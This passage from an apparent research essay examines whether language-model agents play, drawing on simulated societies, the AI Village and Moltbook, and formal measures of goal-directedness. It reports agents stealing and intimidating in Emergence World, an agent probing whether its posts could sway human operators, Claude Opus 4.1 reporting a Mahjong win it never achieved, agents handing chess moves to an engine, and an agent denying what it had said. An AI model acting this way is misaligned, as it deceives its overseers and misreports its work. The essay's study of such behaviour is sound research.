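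The agents in *Project Sid* made up their own local goals, but Cloos and colleagues point out that they did so within traits, community objectives and social mechanisms that the researchers supplied. Tom's Guide therefore overstates the agents' freedom when it says the aim was to see what they would do if left to their own devices. *Project Sid* also measures progress with benchmarks inspired by human civilisation. An agent that becomes a farmer or a guard is useful to the community, so its role is no more play than a human farmer's work is.

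Religion is the most interesting result here, since Huizinga thought ritual had its roots in play. But "transmission" only means that a belief passed from one agent to another. A belief supplied by a programmer can spread as well as one an agent invented, just as the party invitations spread. And an agent given the goal of winning converts is carrying out an assigned task when it preaches, rather than playing.

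A stronger candidate would be a custom that no prompt or seeded memory mentioned and that did not serve the community's objectives. For example, agents might start leaving a flower on a particular block, and later agents might use a different flower or add a step. This could still come from the model's training text, which contains many descriptions of people leaving flowers on things, but it would be much better evidence than a religion that someone had introduced.

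### Emergence World

In both towns, the supplied roles and goals gave the agents plenty to do. A third experiment added the need to stay alive. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated worlds of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days in spring 2026. The worlds had the same roles, rules and starting conditions and differed only in the language models that ran the agents. The company ran each set-up several times and published figures from one representative run.

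Each of the ten agents had a role, such as scientist, explorer, conflict mediator or engineer, with goals to match. None was an entertainer. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, although the agents' tools included commands for several of these. Agents had to earn energy through their actions. Desmarais explains in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that an agent could die by running out of energy or by losing a vote at a council meeting.

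| Model running the agents | Crimes recorded | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Still committing crimes when the run ended |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | World ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |

Emergence AI gave its agents tools for dancing, hugging, waving, creating events and inviting others to them. The company's account mentions no dance, party or game that took place, but its published figures cover crimes, deaths and votes, so they would not show whether agents danced. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) also reports these figures.

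The need for energy makes play less likely, according to both Burghardt's last criterion and surplus resource theory. It doesn't rule play out, since the agents in the Claude world all survived and may well have had energy to spare. The agents in the GPT-5-mini world died because they failed to do what they needed to survive, but that isn't evidence that they were playing instead.

Researchers might already be able to tell from Emergence AI's records whether the dancing was play. The platform logs every action, so they could compare how often each agent used the dance tool with how much energy it had at the time. Play should be more common when agents have plenty of energy. Dancing would look more like a habit if agents did it just as often when close to death, and it would be work if they did it only when it earned energy.

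Most kinds of crime on the list have an obvious use in a world where resources are scarce, though breaking rules for no reason can look like playful mischief. An agent that steals something and keeps it, for example, gains from the theft. To count as play under Burghardt's criteria, theft would have to differ from the serious version. One agent might take another's belongings, give them back and then let itself be robbed in turn. The total of 683 crimes is not enough to tell whether anything like this happened. Emergence AI describes the Claude agents in the mixed world as adopting theft and intimidation to compete or survive, which suggests that their crimes had a serious purpose.

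One agent, Mira, tested the limits of the simulation by posting on a public billboard to see whether its posts could change what the human operators thought. Emergence AI calls this systematic testing. If that is right, Mira was exploring in order to meet a goal it had set itself. The behaviour would look more like play if Mira had kept posting after it knew what effect the posts had. Mira also cast the deciding vote for its own removal, and wrote in its diary that the act "preserves coherence". Nothing about the vote suggests that it was less than serious, and Mira could not repeat it with variations after being removed.

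Voting in the Claude world came closer to a pointless custom. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI suspects that the agents were rubber-stamping proposals. A vote that everyone knows will pass decides little, and people keep up ceremonies of that kind. But proposals that passed changed the rules of the world, and a model trained to be helpful would be expected to agree with whatever someone proposes. Voting would look like a ritual only if the agents treated it differently from a decision, perhaps by inventing formalities that had no effect on the result.

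### Fifty agents and a roast chicken

The Minecraft colony Civ50 had many customs that looked pointless. Y Combinator Labs, the laboratory of a start-up investor, and the start-up Olam Labs put 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into one world for three hours. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* dates the researchers' report to late October 2026. The agents' only instruction was to build a thriving civilisation. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* adds that they could write programs, message each other and save plans in a shared space, and that the researchers gave them no offices or system of government.

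The agents took 90 seconds to cut down nearly every tree within reach. Ada also became their leader, although they hadn't chosen one. Ada's name was first in the directory, and 46 of the 49 other agents sent their first direct message to Ada. By the end, Ada had received 616 direct messages, had drawn up a plan for the settlement and was deciding who could do what.

Then night fell, and monsters killed agents 22 times in the first 20 minutes of the run. Berliner Zeitung and Ámbito count 34 deaths in total, while the technology site Xataka assigns all 34 to the first night. Dying had few consequences, since an agent lost its equipment and reappeared at once, but the colony still became very cautious. After the third night, Ada told the agents to stay in closed, lit shelters until someone gave them a short task. Food ran low, and the agents appointed fishers, cooks and delivery workers. An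 agent called Ines recorded who was hungry and which chest held which fish.

Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertiliser operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. Another agent, Bram, asked 11 others for string to make a fishing rod, then killed a spider to get some. By the time the rod was ready, Bram was too hungry to walk to the water and gave the rod away.

Newspapers found this funny because of the contrast between the procedure and the wheat plant, but nothing in the accounts suggests that any of the agents was joking. The fertiliser job also resembles a game, because appointing an operator is a roundabout way to feed a plant. Suits's test is whether the agents accepted that obstacle so that the activity could take place, and they accepted it to avoid wasting the bone meal. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*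 quotes the researchers as finding the behaviour similar to what they saw when working with coding agents.

In a more instructive incident, Ada threw a roast chicken to Noor, who was hungry, but Esme picked it up and ate it. The agents held a review that explicitly blamed nobody, and made a new rule that rations would go into chests labelled with names instead of being thrown. The English word for throwing appeared in 7 messages before the incident and in 125 afterwards, of which 85 were warnings.

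This is better evidence of a shared rule than the berry taboo, which came from the researchers. The agents in the colony wrote their rule themselves, in plain words, and reminded each other not to throw food even though the game still allowed it. Their messages show that they treated throwing food as something they shouldn't do, but don't prove that everyone obeyed.

Tag needs shared rules, and language-model agents can apparently produce them without help. The rule about chickens protects food that the colony needed, though, so it isn't a game. The review without blame also has an obvious source in the training text, since software companies hold such reviews after something breaks. An equally careful rule about something that didn't matter to the agents, such as who may stand on a particular block, would be much harder to explain by their assigned goal.

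The absence of games in the colony is more interesting because many agents spent part of the run in safe shelters with nothing to do but wait, and they could still send messages. Animals sometimes play when they are safe and idle. But these agents were also short of food, and their only instruction was to build a civilisation, so waiting for orders was arguably the most obedient thing to do. The four press accounts describe no riddles, jokes or contests in the shelters, but they draw on about 5,900 messages and may have left some out, since a journalist would naturally report on the fertiliser operator first. The researchers also ran the experiment only once, with one model. They have published their software, so others could repeat it with plenty of food and no instruction.

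The same team also had agents play games. Ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents and ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents fought each other in Bed Wars, where each team tries to destroy the other's beds. Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT agents used more aggressive and elaborate strategies and won six of seven matches in another game, Mindustry. As with the hide-and-seek agents, winning was the assigned goal. When a fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents found ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking them was impossible. This is a difference in problem-solving, not evidence of whether either team would play a match that nobody had arranged.

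### The missing solo control

None of these experiments put several agents together without a task, scored their behaviour for play and also compared it with how the same agents behaved alone. Anthropic's experiment came closest to having no task, but the model copies had nothing to act on. The town experiments gave agents a world to act in, but also roles, goals or threats. The island experiment had a world, no task and a score for play, but only one agent.

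Results from single agents can't be assumed to hold for groups. In Emergence World, Claude agents committed no crimes when they were only with each other, but Claude agents in the mixed world did. The role, the rules and the model were the same, so the other agents probably made the difference. If other agents can affect whether an agent commits crimes, they might also make it more or less playful.

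Most of what an experiment would need already exists, since the island's software can host several agents. Opus agents produced about 38 catalogued episodes of play each in 30 hours, so two on one island should produce about 76 if company doesn't make them play more. The experimenter would need to provide 24 cubes instead of 12, because two agents sharing 12 might build less for lack of cubes. The judge would also have to score each agent separately, or a pair would seem more playful than a single agent just because there were two.

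Collecting more than 76 episodes would not remove the concern raised by the conversations between copies of Claude. Two agents that can read each other's messages may amplify each other's enthusiasm, and one that hears about a block clock may build a clock too, so the number of episodes could rise while their variety fell. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents should share what they learn, so that one agent's false beliefs don't last. Agent 12 would certainly have benefited from being told how to climb, but it might also have stopped drawing, and a group of agents with the same notes could well end up with the same few pastimes.

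Comparing a live partner with a recording would help to separate copying from playing together. In one condition, an agent would share the island with a live partner. In the other, it would see the same partner's movements and messages from an earlier run, which couldn't respond to anything it did. If the agent built clocks and invented contests just as often with the recording, it was imitating or just had more to look at. A game of catch would soon break down with the recording, which couldn't throw the block back.

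## Language-model agents observed in public settings

Observers on the open internet can't replace an agent's partner with a recording, because they don't control the set-up. But they can follow agents for months, watch models from rival companies interact, and see encounters that nobody planned. Long observation matters for behaviour such as running jokes, which need a history that a colony lasting three hours can hardly build up.

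But these settings lack most of what made the island study informative. Observers usually have no comparison group, they often can't read the agents' prompts, and people can interfere. These problems are smaller in the AI Village, where the organisers publish their instructions, than on Moltbook, where thousands of owners instruct their agents in private.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that each agent has a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. Each agent's prompt contains a description of its situation, the latest events and its own notes, which carry over from one goal to the next. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day, and had grown to 27 agents and eight hours a day by the time Kozobarich wrote *What To Expect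 When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Kozobarich considers the project closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment.

The organisers usually set a new goal each week, such as raising money for charity or running an online shop, and send up to four further messages to steer the agents. Until the summer of 2025, viewers could also write in the chat, and some sent the agents on random quests. Between goals, the agents get holidays and free weeks.

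The most play-like episode comes from the first holiday, in May 2025. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that o3, an OpenAI model, started a hunt for odd Wikipedia articles, which lasted about 12 minutes. o3 then proposed that the four agents take turns writing a story, which ran to more than 160 sentences. Nobody had assigned the story, and it involved make-believe and other agents. But the text drifted into phrases like "Prismatic Governance" and "fertile voids", much as the two copies of Claude drifted towards cosmic unity, so mutual imitation may explain much of the story. On the second day an organiser steered the agents towards choosing their next goal, so we don't know when they would have stopped.

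In later free time, the agents mostly seemed to do work that no one had assigned. AI Digest reports that o3 ran a role-playing game about a heist during a July holiday, but the agents also spent that holiday trying to fix the T-shirt sizes in their shops. In August, one agent suggested an artwork visible from space and another suggested a scavenger hunt. Kozobarich reports that within five minutes the agents had added time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard.

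The organisers' wording may have contributed to this. According to AI Digest, their July message suggested that the agents might prepare for future goals. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in October the organisers told each agent to choose a goal and state it at the start of every day. That week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of computer-generated art, while GPT-5 archived research papers. Both activities fit the instruction, but an agent that played aimlessly would have disobeyed it.

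### A week of games and spreadsheets

On 18 August 2025, the organisers told seven agents to complete as many games as they could in a week. They said in the kickoff message that the agent with the most impressive game-playing skills would win (AI Digest, *Complete as many games as you can in a week!*, 2025). Binksmith's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that the agents won no games. GPT-5 picked Minesweeper after a minute and stayed with it, but spent one and a half of the five days writing a scoresheet and trying to share it. o3 worked on spreadsheets for nearly the whole week. When the organisers reminded it of the goal, it played the number puzzle 2048 for one session, then went back to searching for a spreadsheet that had probably never existed.

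GPT-5's scoresheet at least loosely served the assigned goal, because a contest needs a score. o3's search did not serve that goal, which Binksmith explains partly by o3's notes, still full of old tasks about the missing spreadsheet. The search therefore served a goal left over from earlier, and it hardly varied in five days, so it was not play even though o3 was ignoring an instruction to play games.

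The gaming also looked much like work. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more than 19 games and declared most of them broken after its own misclicks. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to have won at Mahjong Solitaire, although it had not matched any tiles. A false win gives an agent with a quota something to report, but it is of little use to a player who values playing for its own sake. Opus 4.1 may simply have misread its screen, though. The project's own pages disagree about what happened, as AI Digest's summary of the week, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, counts the game as a win and names Opus 4.1 the likely winner.

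In a chess tournament, most agents similarly stopped using the on-screen board and wrote programs that let them play very fast, according to AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess engine, choose their moves. In Suits's terms, those agents had removed the obstacle that makes chess worth playing. AI Digest records that when the organisers assigned games again in 2026, they told the agents to choose their own moves and not to write solvers. The organisers had to impose a restriction that a willing player would accept for the sake of the game.

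When agents are told to play, as with the hide-and-seek agents, their moves can't show whether they would have played anyway. The following week is more informative because the organisers let the agents do whatever they liked. Claude Opus 4 kept playing 2048 and Opus 4.1 kept playing Sudoku, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*.

Even this is weak evidence that the agents were inclined to play. Their notes probably still contained a lot about games, and o3 also kept working on its spreadsheet. Opus 4 celebrated its "FIRST EVER 128 TILE" in the game 2048, although it had made a 256 tile the week before, so its excitement doesn't reliably indicate what it was doing.

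The organisers also repeated the games week without a shared chat. Tekofsky reports that the agents then stuck with the first game they landed on, whereas in the original week they had copied each other's choices. This is close to a solo control and suggests that contact with other agents affected which games they chose, but it doesn't show that contact made them more playful. The Village runs only one lasting copy of each model, so a habit may come from the model or only from that copy's notes.

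Kozobarich describes a later assignment, involving more pretence, in which the agents built a role-playing game while each secretly rolled a die every day. An agent that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. One saboteur tried to use an omelette. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it had rolled a one, then denied having said so. The log shows that this denial was false, but not whether Sonnet was bluffing as part of the game or had confused its private notes with the public chat.

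### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. Meta bought it on 10 March, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026). Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that activates an agent on a schedule and loads files describing its personality and memory.

The site soon became famous for its strangest posts, in which agents wrote manifestos against humanity, claimed to have a secret language and announced a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, with "63 Prophet seats" still available. It also had lighter communities; *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) lists some for humour, puzzles and agent poker. One post in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) mocks the site's many "my human gave me freedom" posts, pointing out that agents write them when their humans are doing something else.

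A mock religion could be good evidence of make-believe if an agent thought of it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans take part in the interactions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt this. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists found that a flaw let people post as any agent. Some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

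### Using timing to look for human influence

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at when they posted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who prompts it by hand will do so at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean:

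CoV = σ / μ

Suppose an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.71 hours, so the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.18. With gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the mean is still 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.8 hours and the CoV is 1.44. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

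The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over 14 days. The method requires at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Of these, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six famous themes to the first account that posted about each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The account that announced Crustafarianism posted at irregular intervals.

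Moltbook's shutdown after a security breach then provided a partial test. Agents had to log in again, which normally required their owners. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts depended on people. Elsewhere, however, Li attributes a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart to scheduled agents, which needed no manual set-up and came back before their owners did. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

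The shutdown may also have distorted the measurement. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, except for one gap of 44 hours, Li's figure for the length of the shutdown. With 19 normal gaps and this long one, the mean is 6 hours, the standard deviation is 8.7 hours and the CoV is 1.45, so the method would classify the agent as human-influenced even though only the shutdown interrupted its schedule. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second, but doesn't mention removing the shutdown gap. If that gap stayed in, some of the accounts behind the famous themes may have been more regular than they seem.

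Posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51 percent of the total before the breach to 0.18 percent after the restart. Li takes this as a sign that people had kept the religion going, but a joke that agents had invented might have faded just as quickly. Li also considers the absurd wording of the religion's first post typical of human creativity, but this is even weaker evidence because language models easily write absurd announcements. A person quite likely started the religion, but the timing of the decline doesn't prove it.

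Some agents seem to have posted without a person typing for them. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) studied three agents whose machine signatures rule out direct human control. These agents borrowed from human culture. For example, they described their own continuity using the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship stays the same when its parts are replaced. Lewis finds that agents tend to use such ideas as engineering metaphors, so what looks like playing with philosophy may have a practical purpose.

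Even when an agent posts on a schedule, its jokes may come from its owner's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such files matter by putting 13 of their own agents on Moltbook for a week. An agent with the default personality averaged 92 words per contribution, and changing only the personality file produced averages from 9 to 261. The researchers didn't score playfulness, but their approach could show whether an agent with no comic persona starts joking anyway.

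There is also little sign that Moltbook's agents played with each other, which, unlike making a joke, requires another agent to respond. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other commented back in only about 1 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. That figure is probably too low, because the data included only 11.6 percent of all comments. But *Form Without Function* (2026) counted about 1.3 million posts and found that 59.6 percent received no comments.

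### A few striking posts among many thousands

People share the posts that amuse them, so what reaches the public is very weak evidence of how often agents are amusing. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that three posts by one agent drew 3,191 comments. The AI Village's organisers publish monthly highlights, and Binksmith acknowledges that they can present only a fraction of what the agents do.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 of Li's 226,938 posts was playful, which makes about 227. Suppose also that readers shared one in 10 of the playful posts but only one in 10,000 of the others. They would then share about 23 playful posts and about 23 others. Someone who saw only the shared posts would think that half of Moltbook was playful, when the true figure was 0.1 percent. In general,

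odds among shared posts = odds among all posts × (sharing rate for playful posts / sharing rate for others)

If one post in 1,000 is playful and playful posts are 1,000 times as likely to be shared as other posts, almost exactly half of shared posts will be playful.

The number of playful posts cannot be estimated from the shared ones without knowing the sharing rates. If readers had shared every playful post, there would be only the same 23, or about one in 10,000 posts. A few owners with a sense of humour could easily have produced that many. By contrast, *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* classes 64.1 percent of posts as related to cryptocurrency, and these would be much less interesting to share as screenshots.

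Even a count of every post could mislead, because some accounts post far more than others. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. If all those posts had been jokes, that account alone would have produced 28 times as many playful posts as the whole site does in the example. Researchers who count playful posts therefore also need to count the accounts that wrote them.

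A random sample would avoid the bias towards amusing posts. If a researcher read 3,000 random posts and found nothing playful, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 percent (the usual 95 percent limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). The Village is a better place to try this, because its organisers have released more than a year of transcripts and their instructions are known. A researcher could pick random hours from the free weeks and count how many contain a game, a story or a joke. The sample would be drawn from all the hours, including uneventful ones such as those o3 spent looking for its spreadsheet.

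## Tests that separate play from goal-directed activity

A random sample of transcripts can show how often agents do things that look like play, but not why they do them. An agent logged throwing blocks at a ring for an hour may be playing, practising, following an instruction the observer hasn't seen, or stuck in a loop. A longer log doesn't necessarily help, as a short proof shows.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

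Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. Its designers would struggle to list everything a good driver does and how much each thing matters, so they might let a program infer the reward from watching people drive.

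Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the main step. If the reward depends only on the state, the agent collects the same reward for its present state whatever it does, so an action matters only through where it leads. A policy π is therefore optimal if, in every state s and for every other action a,

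Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

P is the probability of arriving in state s′, and V(s′) is the agent's expected return from there if it keeps following π. With a reward of zero everywhere, every V is zero, the two sides are equal, and any policy passes. Martin points out in lecture slides, also called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that any constant reward has the same effect, and that multiplying a reward by five doesn't change which behaviour it explains.

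If the reward can also depend on the action, an observer can construct one that fits the behaviour even more closely. The reward is 1 whenever the agent does what the observer saw it do in that state, and 0 otherwise. The observed policy then receives a total discounted reward of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. No policy can receive more than 1 per step, so the observed policy is optimal under this reward, whatever behaviour it produces.

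Behaviour alone can't prove whether an agent has a goal, because every policy is optimal for some goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) illustrate this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone can't move, so lying still is its optimal policy for getting cheese.

An agent rewarded for the actions themselves can also fairly be described as doing them for their own sake. An agent that throws blocks in play and one that earns a point for each of the same throws could leave identical logs.

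Researchers use assumptions to narrow down an agent's possible goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that infers an agent's goal from its path. The method chooses from a list of goals fixed in advance and assumes that the agent takes a nearly shortest route. This may work for an agent heading to a particular place, but an agent that takes a much longer route for fun violates the assumption. The list also doesn't include the possibility that the agent has no destination.

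Play is easier to separate from goal-directed activity in animals than in language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's motives in most situations, while a language model's goals and beliefs are often uncertain. The bumblebee researchers could test each of the likely functions of ball rolling, but nobody has a comparably short list of likely functions for a language model's behaviour.

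Experiments can reveal more about an agent than logs of its behaviour can. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite a proof that an observer who can redesign an agent's environment can in principle identify its goal. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything and always acts optimally, which they think is unlikely to be true of language-model agents. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive limits on how well past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in a new setting, even if an internal model of the world guides it. An experimenter therefore generally has to remove an agent's payoff to find out what the agent does without it.

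### What a measure of goal-directedness detects

Suppose an agent on the island puts the ring on a ledge as a hoop and throws blocks at it from behind a line, although it could walk up and drop them in. Nothing else depends on the result. The agent has set its own goal, and by Suits's definition it may well be playing a game.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It records how much better an observer can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among n actions,

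MEG = max E[ ln π(a|s) − ln(1/n) ]

E is the average over what the agent actually does. π is a model agent that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is how well the action serves the goal and β sets how reliably the model agent picks the better action. The maximum is over all β.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model agent also goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. For a coin flip it is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

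If the hoop is equally likely to be on the thrower's left or right, and the agent throws towards it 95 percent of the time, it scores 0.49 for aiming at the hoop. If dropping a block in always works and throwing it works 40 percent of the time, an agent that always throws still gets the full 0.69 for "getting blocks into the ring". This is because, under MEG, always choosing the worse option is as good evidence that the goal affects the choice as always choosing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be made negative. The thrower would then score 0.49 for its aim and −0.69 for its means, which fits Suits's idea of unnecessary obstacles fairly well. But a delivery robot that goes round a flower bed could produce the same pattern without playing.

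MEG also can't show what a goal is for. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. If a hidden observer paid the thrower for every block in the ring, the thrower would score at least as high for getting blocks into the ring as for getting paid. A high score would show that the throwing has an aim, as a kitten's swipe at a string does, but not whether that aim serves anything else.

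Low scores are ambiguous too. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and optimal agents scored lower for reaching it. When many ways of behaving would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. An agent whose only aim was to build something it hadn't built before would probably score low, even if it pursued that aim constantly. The score also depends on whether the observer measures the right outcome. Computing MEG requires running different policies in the environment, so nobody could do it from a log of Moltbook posts alone.

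### What an agent intends

Work on intention addresses more directly what an activity is for. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for it, provided that action were also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

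The definition also covers instrumental goals. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the coffee machine were already full of beans.

An observer who doesn't know what the agent values can still apply a version of this test by fixing an outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far end of each level. When researchers put the coin right in front of one of these agents, it kept running to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its running. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course.

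For the thrower, the experimenter would put a block in the ring. An agent that only needed a block there would stop throwing, while a player would be more likely to take it out and throw again. In the player's case, the experimenter would then conclude that the agent didn't intend "a block in the ring". It intended something more like "a block in the ring, thrown from behind the line", which an experimenter can't guarantee without letting the agent throw. This account comes closer than the other formal accounts to detecting an activity the agent pursues for its own sake.

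This test has two weaknesses. First, it matches behaviour to intention by assuming that the agent responds optimally to every change, but an agent stuck in a loop would also keep throwing. Second, an agent can have several reasons at once, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes. If the thrower is playing and also practising for a later task, filling the ring removes neither reason.

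With language models, the intervention can change what the agent is doing. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But GPT-4 may have recognised what the instructions were for only when the user named the explosive, or the extra sentence may have made it weigh helpfulness and harm differently. An agent told that its tower will disappear could likewise be responding to the wording rather than the loss of the tower.

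### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the best result its abilities allow. Suppose the thrower gets 24 blocks into the ring in an hour, a random agent gets none, and the thrower could have got 60 in by dropping them. Its score is 24/60 = 0.4. If the experimenter knows about the line and counts only throws, and the most the agent could get in is 25, the score is 24/25 = 0.96. The agent therefore looks half-hearted or almost fully committed, depending on whether the experimenter knows the rule.

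A low score isn't a sign of play, because a model can score low by cutting corners. This happened when Everitt and colleagues asked models available in early 2025 to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only roughly. All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a building task than when it was the whole task, and most built worse towers than their abilities allowed.

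In another test, a tower of up to 15 blocks fell when it reached a certain height, and Everitt and colleagues counted rebuilding it as a sign of commitment to the goal. Children at play also rebuild fallen towers, often after knocking them over themselves, so persistence doesn't distinguish work from play either. Everitt and colleagues measured only commitment to the goal in the prompt, and they say models may have other goals from training.

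Arghal and colleagues found behaviour that an observer could easily take for idle curiosity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, walk to a goal in small text mazes. When a maze contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar, equally useless symbol would test this. If the model ignored the symbol, the detours would have come from a learned cue rather than an interest in objects.

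They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. A detour that looks pointless may therefore be an efficient route to the goal's location in that representation.

Researchers are a long way from using probes to distinguish play from goal-directed activity, since probes can barely recover a model's moves through a maze. At best, they identified the next move 66 percent of the time and a full sequence of five moves 7 percent of the time. Preliminary attempts to alter the model's moves by editing a single layer had no effect.

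### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can still change the thrower's situation and see what it does. The island's software makes this easier because it can save a world and its agent and resume them later. The experimenter could make 20 copies of the thrower mid-session, change one thing about the situation for ten copies and leave the other ten alone. Separate runs would make a poorer comparison, since the island agents developed very different habits from identical starting points.

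The table shows what each explanation of the throwing predicts.

| Change | Working for a result | Exploring | Habit or loop | Playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the payoff | Stops | Continues until the throws are predictable | Continues | Continues |
| Charge energy for each throw | Continues while the result is worth the cost | Gives up familiar throws first | Continues until the energy runs out | Throws less, and stops when energy is low |
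| Put a block in the ring | Stops | May inspect it, then tries other throws | Continues unchanged | Takes it out or sets a new challenge |
| Announce that blocks and notes will be erased | Stops if the result had to last | Explores less if the knowledge was for later | Continues | Continues |

Switching off a trained agent's reward has no effect while its weights stay fixed, so to remove a payoff, the experimenter has to continue training without the reward, at a temperature low enough that the entropy bonus doesn't keep idle movements going. With a language-model agent, the experimenter has to delete mentions of the payoff from the agent's notes as well as its prompt, or the agent may keep pursuing it, as o3 did with its spreadsheet. A group of agents that never had the payoff would be a useful comparison.

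Experimenters can raise the energy an activity requires in steps, for example from 1 unit per throw to 2, 4 and 8. Psychologists measure human motivation in a similar way, by asking for more and more work for the same reward. The level at which an agent stops shows how much energy it will give up for the activity, but agents doing goal-directed work also stop at some level. Varying the agent's energy reserves while keeping the energy per throw fixed is more informative. Burghardt's criteria imply that play should stop when reserves run low and resume after recharging, although an agent that puts off unimportant work until it has recharged would look the same.

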